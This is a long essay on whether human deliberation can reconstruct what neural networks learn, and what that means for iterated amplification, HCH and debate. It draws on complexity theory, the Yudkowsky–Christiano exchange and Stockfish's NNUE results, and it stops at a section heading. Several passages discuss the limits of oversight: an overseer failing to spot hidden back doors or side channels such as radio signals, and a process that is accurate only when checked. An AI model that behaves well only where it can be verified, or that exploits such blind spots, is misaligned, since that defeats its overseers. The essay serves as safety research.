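# Can human deliberation reconstruct what machines learn from data? The evidence, and what it means for iterated amplification

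## Iterated amplification, and what it means for a skill to be out of reach

Doctors have examined the living retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-nineteenth century without learning to tell from it whether a patient is a man or a woman. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin and colleagues, 2017) unexpectedly showed that an image classifier can, with a model that reached an AUC of 0.97. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached 0.93 without writing any code, and remarked that retina specialists cannot readily do the task. The 26 ophthalmologists tested in *Artificial intelligence,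 explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues) had no training in what to look for and did no better than chance.

Skills like this one are a problem for a family of proposals in AI safety. The central proposal is iterated amplification, a way of training a system on questions too hard for any one person to answer or judge. Its training signal comes from deliberation, meaning explicit step-by-step reasoning that one person can state and another can follow. The classifier's skill is instead a learned competence, which a model acquires from data or from playing against itself, without anyone giving it rules. If deliberation cannot arrive at some of what such training arrives at, then a system built on deliberation will lack abilities that rival systems have, and people who rely on deliberation may be unable to supervise those rivals.

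### How a network comes by a skill

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, often many millions of them. Training starts from random weights and improves them by small changes. The crudest way to do this is to try changes blindly. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives the example of a program that starts with a random tic-tac-toe strategy, alters a handful of its moves, keeps the alteration if the new version beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent replaces the blind trials with a calculation. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, a formula combines its errors into one number, the loss L, and calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight at once. Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, ∇L for the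 slopes and η for the step size.

After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers, and the skill is somewhere in its weights. Nobody has written down a rule, and training does not produce a written one. There is also no settled theory from which to work one out. Ghosh, Guth and colleagues (2026) were still arguing that a scientific theory of training, and of what networks represent internally, is emerging.

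### The loop

Training a model by gradient descent requires a way to score its answers. When a model predicts a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, the patient's record provides the score, and in Go the rules do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that have no such source, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. We could train a model to imitate human opinions of transit designs, but those opinions may be poor. We could instead train it on how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The paper proposes having a person judge the answers with help from the model being trained.

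In iterated amplification, a person, H, receives a question and asks the current model, X, smaller questions whose answers would be useful. H then uses X's replies to compose an answer to the original question. This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X learns to give H's final answer directly. The process then repeats with the improved model. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, and it soon does most of the splitting and combining. At first X answers at random, so H answers the few questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. After that, H can always use X's help to answer slightly harder questions than X can answer alone, and X learns from those answers.

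*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example. Someone asks a model whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it cannot answer. The person then asks how to measure solubility, and the model replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. In answer to two more questions, the model says that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the figures and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Splitting the question worked because the model already had both figures and had failed only to compare them, but it would not have supplied figures the model lacked.

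Repetition makes the gains compound. In one of the tests that Christiano and colleagues ran, the model is given a new shuffling σ of up to 64 items and must work out where item x ends up after k applications of it. Each look-up gives one application, so H can manage two or three without help. Once X has learned those, H can manage four to seven by asking X twice, because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and adding one look-up when the number is odd. Each further stage doubles the range, up to 63. The loop needed about 7,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples for similar tasks. However, a hand-written program played H in all five tests, so the results are evidence about whether the loop is stable and efficient, but not about whether people can split up the questions they care about.

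Something close to this loop had already produced a superhuman player. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, chooses each move with a 1,600-step search guided by its network, and it trains the network to predict the result of the search. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* treats this as a proof of concept for the method. The analogy is good, but the rules of Go determine who won, while nothing outside the loop in iterated amplification determines whether an answer is good. The only standard is the one implicit in how H picks sub-questions and weighs the replies.

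### The ideal limit, and a relative

If the loop ran forever and every imitation were perfect, the result would be a person who can put questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Paul Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three interpretations of it: a philosophical stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement, a partly specified design for an AI system, and a model of computation whose powers can be studied like those of an idealised computer.

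Treating HCH as a model of computation helps show which skills are out of reach. Let ∅ be a policy that does nothing, and let A⁺ be whatever a person can do with copies of policy A as helpers. Then ∅⁺ is a procedure that consults only the person. The next stage, ∅⁺⁺, consults the person and ∅⁺, which amounts to consulting the person many more times. The same holds at every stage, and under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a fixed point very like HCH. No number of rounds will produce a skill that this fixed point lacks. Christiano's 2016 essay calls the dividing line an obstruction, meaning a partition of the possible policies into a lower and an upper set, such that amplifying a policy from the lower set never gives anything as good as a policy from the upper set.

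The finished model need not solve problems the way the tree of people does. Christiano and colleagues expect it to stop splitting problems into parts and find its own methods for treating each problem as a whole, so it may use no more verbal reasoning than the retinal classifier does. Amplification determines only the answers the model is trained to give, which are the answers the tree would give. If the tree cannot work out a patient's sex from a photograph, the right answer will appear in the training data only by luck.

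This hardly matters for retinas, because one can use the hospital's records. It matters more for judgements that have no such records and draw on many of these skills at once, such as whether a transit plan is good or a course of action is safe. A system trained on outcomes can use everything it has learned to pursue its own goals, while the amplified person can use only what deliberation recovers. This makes it hard for the scheme to be competitive, which means that a safe method should require only slightly more resources and perform only slightly worse than the unsafe one it replaces.

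Debate is closely related to iterated amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two models each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, when asked where someone should go on vacation, one model, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not come in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two opponents, each trying to win, thought strongest, rather than all the considerations. Basic amplification requires a person, or a model imitating one, to think of the right sub-questions. Debate has an advantage when there are too many possible sub-questions to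 choose from, because the opponent finds the weak spot. Both methods still require a person to follow the last step.

### Four barriers

When people say that no amount of thought would yield a skill, they may have quite different obstacles in mind.

One reason a skill can be out of reach is a lack of data, when nobody in the process has observed the relevant facts. Christiano gives a pure example in which a brain holds a random function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to recite the string to the brain's owner at one bit per second and hear the reply. If the whole amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can finish reciting a string of more than N bits, and the values for shorter strings carry no information about the values for longer ones, so better reasoning doesn't help. Irving and colleagues concede that debate has the same limit,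 since it cannot settle how a coin fell if nobody may look at the coin. The link between sex and the appearance of the retina is presumably also out of reach for a reasoner who has never seen a labelled photograph, although someone who knew enough physiology might conceivably derive part of it.

In Go, the obstacle is computation. The rules fit on a page and contain all the information needed to determine the best move in any position, but deriving that move requires searching a tree of possible continuations too large for anyone to write out. More helpers and more time help with this obstacle, which is why amplification is attractive. A real system can use only as many helpers as its budget allows, while HCH has no such limit.

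A rule can also be quick to apply, with all the relevant facts visible, and still have no short statement. For example, a book could list the result of a coin toss for each of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty bits. Anyone could look up an entry in a minute. But there would almost certainly be no summary much shorter than the book, so nobody could learn or teach the rule, or give a reason for any entry beyond the entry itself. We can call this the barrier of description. Few real skills are this hard to summarize, but many, including human ones, seem to have some of the same difficulty. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it to judge cases but cannot consciously consult it. A model that learns to predict their judgements holds the same knowledge in a form that a computer can search, so it may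 outperform the people it imitates.

A tree of people might get around the problem by dividing a long rule among them, one page each. Christiano considers how hard this would be by imagining a textbook on general relativity written by copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each of whom works for only one day. Perhaps no copy could understand the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across thousands of copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He thought this sounded like a hard problem, which seems right.

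Another barrier is perceptual, because people may be unable to see the features that carry the information. Korot and colleagues ran their classifier on photographs of such poor quality that they had excluded them as ungradable, and its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 77.0%. They suspect that it responds to differences in brightness between pixels that are too slight for the human eye. This is the easiest of the four barriers to remove, because a printout of the pixel values contains everything the photograph does and anyone can read numbers. But the printout is a very long list, and if the rule that connects it to the patient's sex is also long, a descriptive barrier remains.

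### What counts as deliberation

How much these barriers rule out depends on what the deliberating person is allowed to do. On the strictest reading, a person or a tree of copies can only reason from what they already know and the case in front of them, so any skill that requires data they lack is out of reach.

A more liberal reading also gives the people deliberating access to the data. They may study the labelled photographs, form hypotheses and test them, as scientists do. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations that picks up a cycle no astronomer has noticed. People with the same records could find the cycle too, if they thought to look for it. But access to the data does not remove the barrier of description, because a regularity with no compact form is hard to guess.

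The most liberal reading allows people to carry out a learning algorithm by hand. Gradient descent is largely multiplication and addition, which clerks can do with pencils, so on this reading the claim that no amount of deliberation could reproduce a learned competence is false if people have the training data. But it would take them a very long time. Korot and colleagues report using 581 node-hours of computing, where a node-hour is one hour on eight graphics processors. If each processor performed ten trillion operations a second, a clerk who did one operation every ten seconds would need roughly fifty trillion years to repeat that computation.

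The liberal reading deserves to be taken seriously because the proposals themselves allow something like it. Christiano's early notion of "considered judgment", as quoted in *Epistemology of HCH*, lets the person use programming and experiments. The strongest amplification scheme in his 2016 essay lets the copies share a large memory and run programs on it, so they could have a machine do the arithmetic.

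But an overseer who gets a skill this way gains less than it seems. One clerk can state each multiplication and another can follow it, so each line passes as deliberation, though no clerk knows what the finished network responds to. Supervision was built out of human judgement so that somebody along the way would notice an answer that served a bad end, and here nobody can. The overseer ends up with the same opaque network that a competitor could have trained in the ordinary way, and still has to decide whether to trust it.

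### Producing, explaining and checking

Asking whether people can reconstruct a skill can mean asking whether they can produce its results, explain them, or check them. A person may be able to do one of these but not another, as a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan shows. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the story as a test case for HCH. Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street whose houses are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a nested expression that solved the problem for streets of every length, but he could say little about how he had found it.

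The answer is easy to check, since both sides come to 20,706 when n = 288 and x = 204. Producing it takes only patience, because the condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2 and there are 451 values of n to try. We can also explain why it is right. Substituting m = 2n + 1 turns the condition into m² − 8x² = 1, a well-known type of equation whose solutions can be generated with continued fractions. There is no comparable explanation of how the answer came to Ramanujan. But deliberation may also reach a result that first came from an unexplained flash of insight, so not knowing how someone found a result is poor evidence that it is out of reach.

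Specialists who haven't been trained for the task can neither produce nor explain the retinal classifier's answers, but anyone with the patients' records can check thousands of them. With AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go and chess, a novice can't tell whether a move is good just by looking at it. But Irving and colleagues point out that a second copy of the program can supply the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. One game doesn't prove whether the move was good, but it gives the novice evidence they can understand.

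What an overseer must be able to do depends on how one builds the loop. In the 2018 experiments, the model imitates the amplified person's answers, so the amplified person has to be able to produce them. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications the amplified person would score the model's answers instead, which requires only the ability to check them. This is a much weaker requirement, so scoring may work for skills where imitation fails. When the overseer can't check an answer against a record or by playing out a game, the best remaining reason to trust it is an explanation of why the model gave it.

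## Theory: what unlimited deliberation can compute and what it cannot know

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their length, and it offers one way to measure how much a person gains from unlimited help. The class P contains the problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time procedure can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge in a debate with a polynomial-time procedure and worked out which problems perfect debaters could then settle. If the number of statements in the debate is also polynomial in the problem's length, the debaters can settle every problem in a much larger class, PSPACE.

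A problem is in PSPACE if a machine can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. For example, someone can analyse a board game with a pencil, an eraser and enough paper to record one game. They write down a line of play to the end, erase the last move, try a different one, and continue until they have tried every line. They never need more paper, even though the analysis could take longer than the universe has existed.

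### How a weak judge settles a hard question

Irving and colleagues illustrate their result by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so if hers add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After about twenty halvings, she is left with a false claim about a single number. The judge does some addition and tests whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

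For numbers of n binary digits, such a debate takes about n rounds, while the best direct method known to Irving and colleagues takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The general proof has the same structure. With no debate, the judge can answer only problems in P. With one statement from Alice, the judge can check a solution, which gives NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further exchange adds a layer of "there is a move such that, for every answer, there is a move". A polynomial number of layers gives PSPACE. Irving and colleagues expected amplification to have similar power, because recursion of polynomial depth, in which questions split into sub-questions, also defines PSPACE.

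*Debate is efficient with your time*, a February 2026 paper, proves that for essentially the same class of problems, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, that is about 20 bits multiplied by a fixed constant.

The halving trick also works for checking a long simulation, but only if the simulation is deterministic. Alice states the result at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error. When chance enters at each step, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues left open whether a natural form of debate could handle this. The gap matters for practical questions, since a forecast of how a transit system will fare over ten years, for example, is a simulation with chance at each step.

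### From PSPACE to everything computable

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other proposals. He assumed that the person can solve any problem in P and none outside it, that the models are as powerful as they need to be, and that the person can consult them during training. A proposal then "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow some strategy such that a model trained perfectly against it always answers correctly. The person doesn't have to be able to verify the answers.

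Besides debate and amplification, Hubinger considered several relatives. In approval-based amplification, the person scores the model's answers with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, models trained earlier help the person to evaluate later ones. In market making, one model predicts what the person will end up believing, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination is an addition to debate that lets one debater question an earlier copy of the other. Hubinger soon improved several of his results in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which gives this list:

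| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable in polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | HCH with plain text messages, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Any yes-or-no problem that a computer can decide in finite time | HCH with pointers, market making with pointers |

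These are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its row shows. A pointer is a short label for a text of any length. A copy can pass on the pointer without reading the whole text.

The proofs for HCH all have the copies simulate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves along a tape and changes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. In the first version, each copy receives the whole tape, performs one step and passes the new tape to another copy. The tape must be short enough for a person to read, which limits the method to PSPACE. In the improved version, no copy sees the tape. A copy answers a question such as "What symbol is in cell 7,041 after step 90,000?" by asking other copies about the machine and the tape one step earlier. Even an exponentially large step number has only polynomially many digits, so a person can write it down, and the method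 reaches EXP. With pointers, the tape can be arbitrarily long.

The copies in these trees look up entries in a table without thinking about the problem, and they would do just as well if they had no idea what the machine was computing. The results measure how large a computation the copies could carry out by following instructions.

Readers of the 2020 post also doubted that the complexity classes tell us much about people. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so a safety argument about perfectly trained models doesn't cover the models people will build. Another pointed out that complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve any small logic puzzle of a type that is intractable in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem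 is in P. Irving and colleagues had themselves presented the classes as an analogy and did not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE.

Chess shows how far the ideal is from anything practical. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 80 half-moves (one player's turn each). The full tree therefore has about 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³ lines, or more if longer games are included. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe examined a billion lines a second, checking them all would take more than 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Skipping lines that a sensible opponent would never allow reduces the number, at best, to about its square root, which is still more than 10⁶¹.

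HCH has no limit on computation, so it can play perfect chess. Each copy takes one position and asks other copies about the positions that can follow it, and the tree is only about 80 levels deep. Deliberation can match any chess engine in principle, but nobody will do it this way. A debate about who is winning needs to play out only one game, but the two players must already know which moves to make. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can prove that a winning strategy exists without knowing how to find it.

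### Facts that nobody has observed

In complexity theory, the question contains everything that determines the answer, but many questions about the world do not. Suppose that a fair coin has landed under a cup and a group of people, with unlimited time and helpers, must say which side is up. Let g be the probability that they eventually say "heads". Nothing they do depends on how the coin landed, so the probability that they are right is ½g + ½(1 − g) = ½, whatever their strategy. For twenty coins, the chance of getting all of them right is about one in a million, however long the group thinks. Knowing that a coin is biased would help, but somebody would first have to learn that fact about the coin.

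The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, is a general form of this argument. Whatever people compute from their data, the result carries no more information about the world than the data did. The theorem uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, which ignores how much computation it takes to extract that information, so it can seem to imply that computation adds nothing useful. For example, anyone who has the number 8,633 has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about its two prime factors, even if they can't do the long division needed to find them.

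*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Computation alone can increase usable information in this sense. For example, factoring 8,633 by hand into 89 × 97 makes the factors usable. The data processing inequality still limits the total information, however, so no calculation will show which factor a person thought of first.

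An observer with little time can also mistake a lack of computation for a lack of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides data into the structure that a limited observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. The remainder may come from a short deterministic program, such as a pseudorandom number generator, in which case more computation would reveal the pattern. More deliberation can therefore uncover some facts that seemed unknowable, but only those the data already determined.

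Lechner and colleagues think that this is where most of AI's advantage lies. As far as anyone knows, a standard (perhaps quantum) computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer, so even a very advanced AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If so, the theorems about PSPACE concern the less important part of the gap between people and machines.

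They also studied whether debaters can learn what a judge would accept. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. In some cases, opposed debaters can never learn the truth, while cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also lead to many more mistakes. For some problems that a learner could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the true answers, the number of mistakes exceeds k only by an amount that grows more slowly than k. These are worst-case results, and debaters may do better in actual debates.

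### Running a network by hand

A trained network's weights already contain what it learned from its data, so people who have the weights don't need the data. If one evaluation of the network takes 10⁸ multiplications and a person needs ten seconds for each, the evaluation takes that person 10⁹ seconds. That is about 32 years of nonstop work, or about 140 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A million copies of the person would each do a hundred multiplications, which would take about 17 minutes plus some waiting, because each layer needs the results of the one before.

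HCH could therefore execute the network by hand and give exactly the same answers. It could also play strong chess or Go. Consulting a network of this size 1,600 times per move, the number of search steps AlphaGo Zero uses, would take about 51,000 person-years per move. That is impractical, but it is far less work than examining 10¹²³ lines. So the claim that no amount of deliberation can reproduce a learned skill is, taken literally, false for anyone who has the weights.

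Like the clerks who train a network by hand, though, the copies would not understand the skill, and they would reproduce any flaw in it. If the network misreads photographs from one make of camera, careful clerks will repeat every misreading. They won't find the flaw by checking each other's arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about aligning powerful AI, made a broader version of this point in a 2018 critique of capability amplification. He drew on John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, and that the man's lack of understanding leaves him unable to influence what it says. If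 the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Similarly, a large organisation of kind people who each perform one step of a computation may produce something that isn't kind, because their kindness can affect only the things they understand.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can carry out a harmful computation, but argued that harmful aims come from specific pressures in the system to optimise for something. He hoped to begin with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding the pressures, and repeat. On this view, the copies must refuse steps such as executing an opaque network by hand.

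Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether the copies could make progress without running a machine that none of them understood. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a person who starts with only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and is then replaced by a fresh copy. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training networks that uses information about how the slopes of the loss change. He saw no everyday metaphor that would convey the idea to someone without calculus, and he suspected that the copies could succeed only by operating such a machine. Christiano expected that such groups could do tasks he considered even harder. He called it a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

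Yudkowsky also doubted that thinking for longer always helps. A Go network that improves when it runs for a hundred steps may stop improving after that, and without the rules of Go to score it, no one could tell that it had stopped. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers. Much of his case depends on that belief, and I find no argument for it in the exchange.

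Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed what an overseer can check. An overseer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. Yudkowsky saw perfect imitation of a trustworthy person as a way around the problem, but he argued that this would take a more powerful AI than outperforming the person would. Christiano agreed, and hoped instead that a stronger overseer could have insight into the weaker model's reasoning. If that turned out to be impossible, he wrote, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to the approach. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion operations a second finishes 10⁸ multiplications about a hundred trillion times faster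 than one clerk, so running networks by hand is relevant only to what is possible.

Judges in a debate can be in the same position as the clerks. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference: free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so free functors are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can formalise, and a judge can't assess that reasoning by its form alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later paper on arguments too tangled for an honest debater to locate the flaw, makes this dependence on human judgement explicit. It models the plan of an argument as a machine and human judgement as an oracle that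 the machine consults, ideally rarely.

### Knowing everything the machine knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what the overseer would need instead of mere execution. The paper compares an overseer A, such as a debate or HCH, with a computation C. We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, so we infer its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth. A epistemically dominates C if A's beliefs are better informed than any we could reasonably ascribe to C.

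"Better informed" can't mean "closer to the truth on every question", because a badly informed system is sometimes right by luck. The definition therefore relies on the expectations E of someone who is assessing both. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations and E₂ the machine's. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two believe,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

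Suppose the assessor learns that the overseer estimates a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse, while the machine's estimate is 60%. If the overseer dominates the machine, the assessor's own estimate will be 10%, because the overseer has already taken account of whatever led to the machine's estimate. A family of overseers is universal if, for every computation C, the member assigned to C dominates it. Christiano wanted this to hold with only modest extra computation, so that HCH with a budget of kN steps, for some constant k, would dominate anything that HCH could compute in N steps.

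Universality would solve the problem of the hidden radio transmitter. If a machine proposes a computer design with a back door that would work, a universal overseer knows about the back door. But this guarantee depends on who is assessing the overseer, which can't be universal from the standpoint of someone who knows facts it lacks.

The hard case is a computation that searches for any program that predicts past data well, then applies that program to new data, which is roughly what training a network does. Christiano allows HCH to see the data too, so it can confirm that the program works. If the program reasons from recognisable premises, HCH can test them against the data and follow the deductions. He also describes a stranger program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large matrix, subject to certain constraints, to maximise its determinant, then reads the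 forecast from one corner. Anyone can compare the forecasts with the market, but the other entries amount to beliefs about other events, and nobody has told the overseer what each row stands for.

Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner would find the right reading of the table because that reading would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed, but he called this speculative. A readable argument for why a method works may be much longer than the method, and some good methods may have no such argument. He worried more about opaque computations that "just work" than about machines that design other machines by explicit reasoning, since an overseer can follow the reasoning.

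### Ramanujan, and the price of understanding

Alex Zhu raised this worry in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Mathematicians have proved almost all of the nearly 3,900 results Ramanujan compiled, so explicit reasoning can verify what he found. But Zhu saw no reason to think that breaking the reasoning into verbal steps would reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan to those results. A universal overseer would seem to need those intuitions to dominate an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did.

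The example of Ramanujan is weaker than it looks. A later commenter observed that an experienced mathematician could reduce the street puzzle to a standard equation within a minute, and that continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan had recorded in a notebook that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways, years before his famous remark about it, so Berndt does not consider the remark a flash of insight. Ramanujan's intuition may have been deliberation that practice had made fast. That gives some hope for recovering human intuitions, but less for recovering what a neural network has learned, because the network never had explicit steps to speed up.

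Christiano's answer to the objection was that an overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. This becomes a problem when the same intuition also supports claims that nobody can check. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about AI safety, replied that a good record is no evidence for "this process outputs true statements" over "this process outputs true statements whenever I can check". Both hypotheses predict the record equally well, so by Bayes' rule checking doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Christiano questioned whether the second hypothesis would start out nearly as probable as the first, and added that it leads to catastrophe only if the process is actively working towards one. This seems a fair reply for a process like linear regression, which in his view contains no knowledge that its user lacks, but it is less reassuring for one that might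 have aims of its own.

Dai's other doubt concerned the amount of computation required. To dominate the theorem-prover, HCH would presumably have to reverse-engineer it, work out why its methods succeed, and perhaps develop new theory, such as a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He saw no reason why this should take only k times as long as running the prover. If k is 10 and the prover runs for a million steps, the overseer gets ten million. If the computation needed to understand the prover grows with the square of the number of steps the prover takes, the overseer needs a trillion, and Dai thought it might grow faster than any polynomial. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to learn only what knowledge the model contains, without understanding everything the model does. That reduces the computation needed by an unknown amount, and later research on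 eliciting latent knowledge returns to the same concern.

A commenter on Zhu's post suggested a weaker requirement for an overseer that only has to filter out dangerous computations. It would label as problematic anything it could not understand within kN steps, so it would not need to match Ramanujan. But it would lose every skill that works for reasons it can't discover in time, even harmless ones, while a less cautious competitor kept them all. It would have to reject the retinal classifier, for example, because it would have no explanation of what in the photograph reveals a patient's sex.

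## Head-to-head measurement: chess engines and text prediction

If an overseer rejects every skill that people can't explain, the system performs worse, and chess is one of the few fields where anyone has measured by how much. Between August 2020 and July 2023, Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, contained two methods of judging a position. People had written one as a set of rules, and a neural network had learned the other. The rest of the program was the same, so the developers could compare the two methods by playing tens of thousands of games between them.

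### Search and evaluation

A chess engine searches the tree of possible moves and replies until time runs out. The search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the engine also needs an evaluation, a formula that scores the last position in each line, usually in pawns. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side picks its best move.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White ahead by 0.2 pawns. After the second, one reply leaves White ahead by 3 pawns, but another leaves White behind by 5. Black would choose that one, so White should play the first move. Once the engine finds that reply, it doesn't have to examine any others to the second move, because it already knows the move is worse than the first. Stockfish's method, alpha-beta search, uses this shortcut throughout the tree of possible moves. On the fastest hardware,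 Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second.

The hand-written evaluation added up terms for concepts that chess players use, such as material, attacks on the king, and pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Each term needed a number. Experts agree that a knight on a protected square deep in enemy territory is an asset, but can't say whether it is worth 20 or 35 hundredths of a pawn.

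The developers found such numbers by playing games. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the procedure. If a bonus currently stands at 20, one copy of the engine might use 16 and another 24. The two play a pair of games, and the bonus moves a small step towards the winner's value. After thousands of pairs it settles. Any change to the program must then pass tests in further games, first at about ten seconds per player and then at about a minute. One minor simplification needed 38,008 short games and 91,232 longer ones to pass. The games run on volunteers' computers, which at one point in 2019 were playing 25,600 games a minute.

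### What the network gained

Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

The network Stockfish adopted in August 2020 is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a design from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are little more than the pieces' positions. A move changes only a few inputs, so the network can reuse most of its previous calculation and run fast enough on an ordinary processor to be used during a search.

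Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two matches between the network version and the hand-written version. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. That is 37,825 points, or 63.0%, and solving the formula for d gives a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 games with more time and more processing power, the lead was 89 Elo.

Later networks did better. According to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of the project's wiki, the hand-written evaluation is about 250 Elo weaker than the network, which corresponds to an expected score of 19%. The network is stronger even though it typically halves the number of positions the engine can examine per second.

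By July 2023 the hand-written evaluation code made up about a quarter of the program, and the engine used it only for positions that were already nearly decided. The developers had kept it partly because they hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. According to their note, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, that never happened. They deleted the code, which weakened the engine by about 2 Elo. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it.

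### AlphaZero, and chess without search

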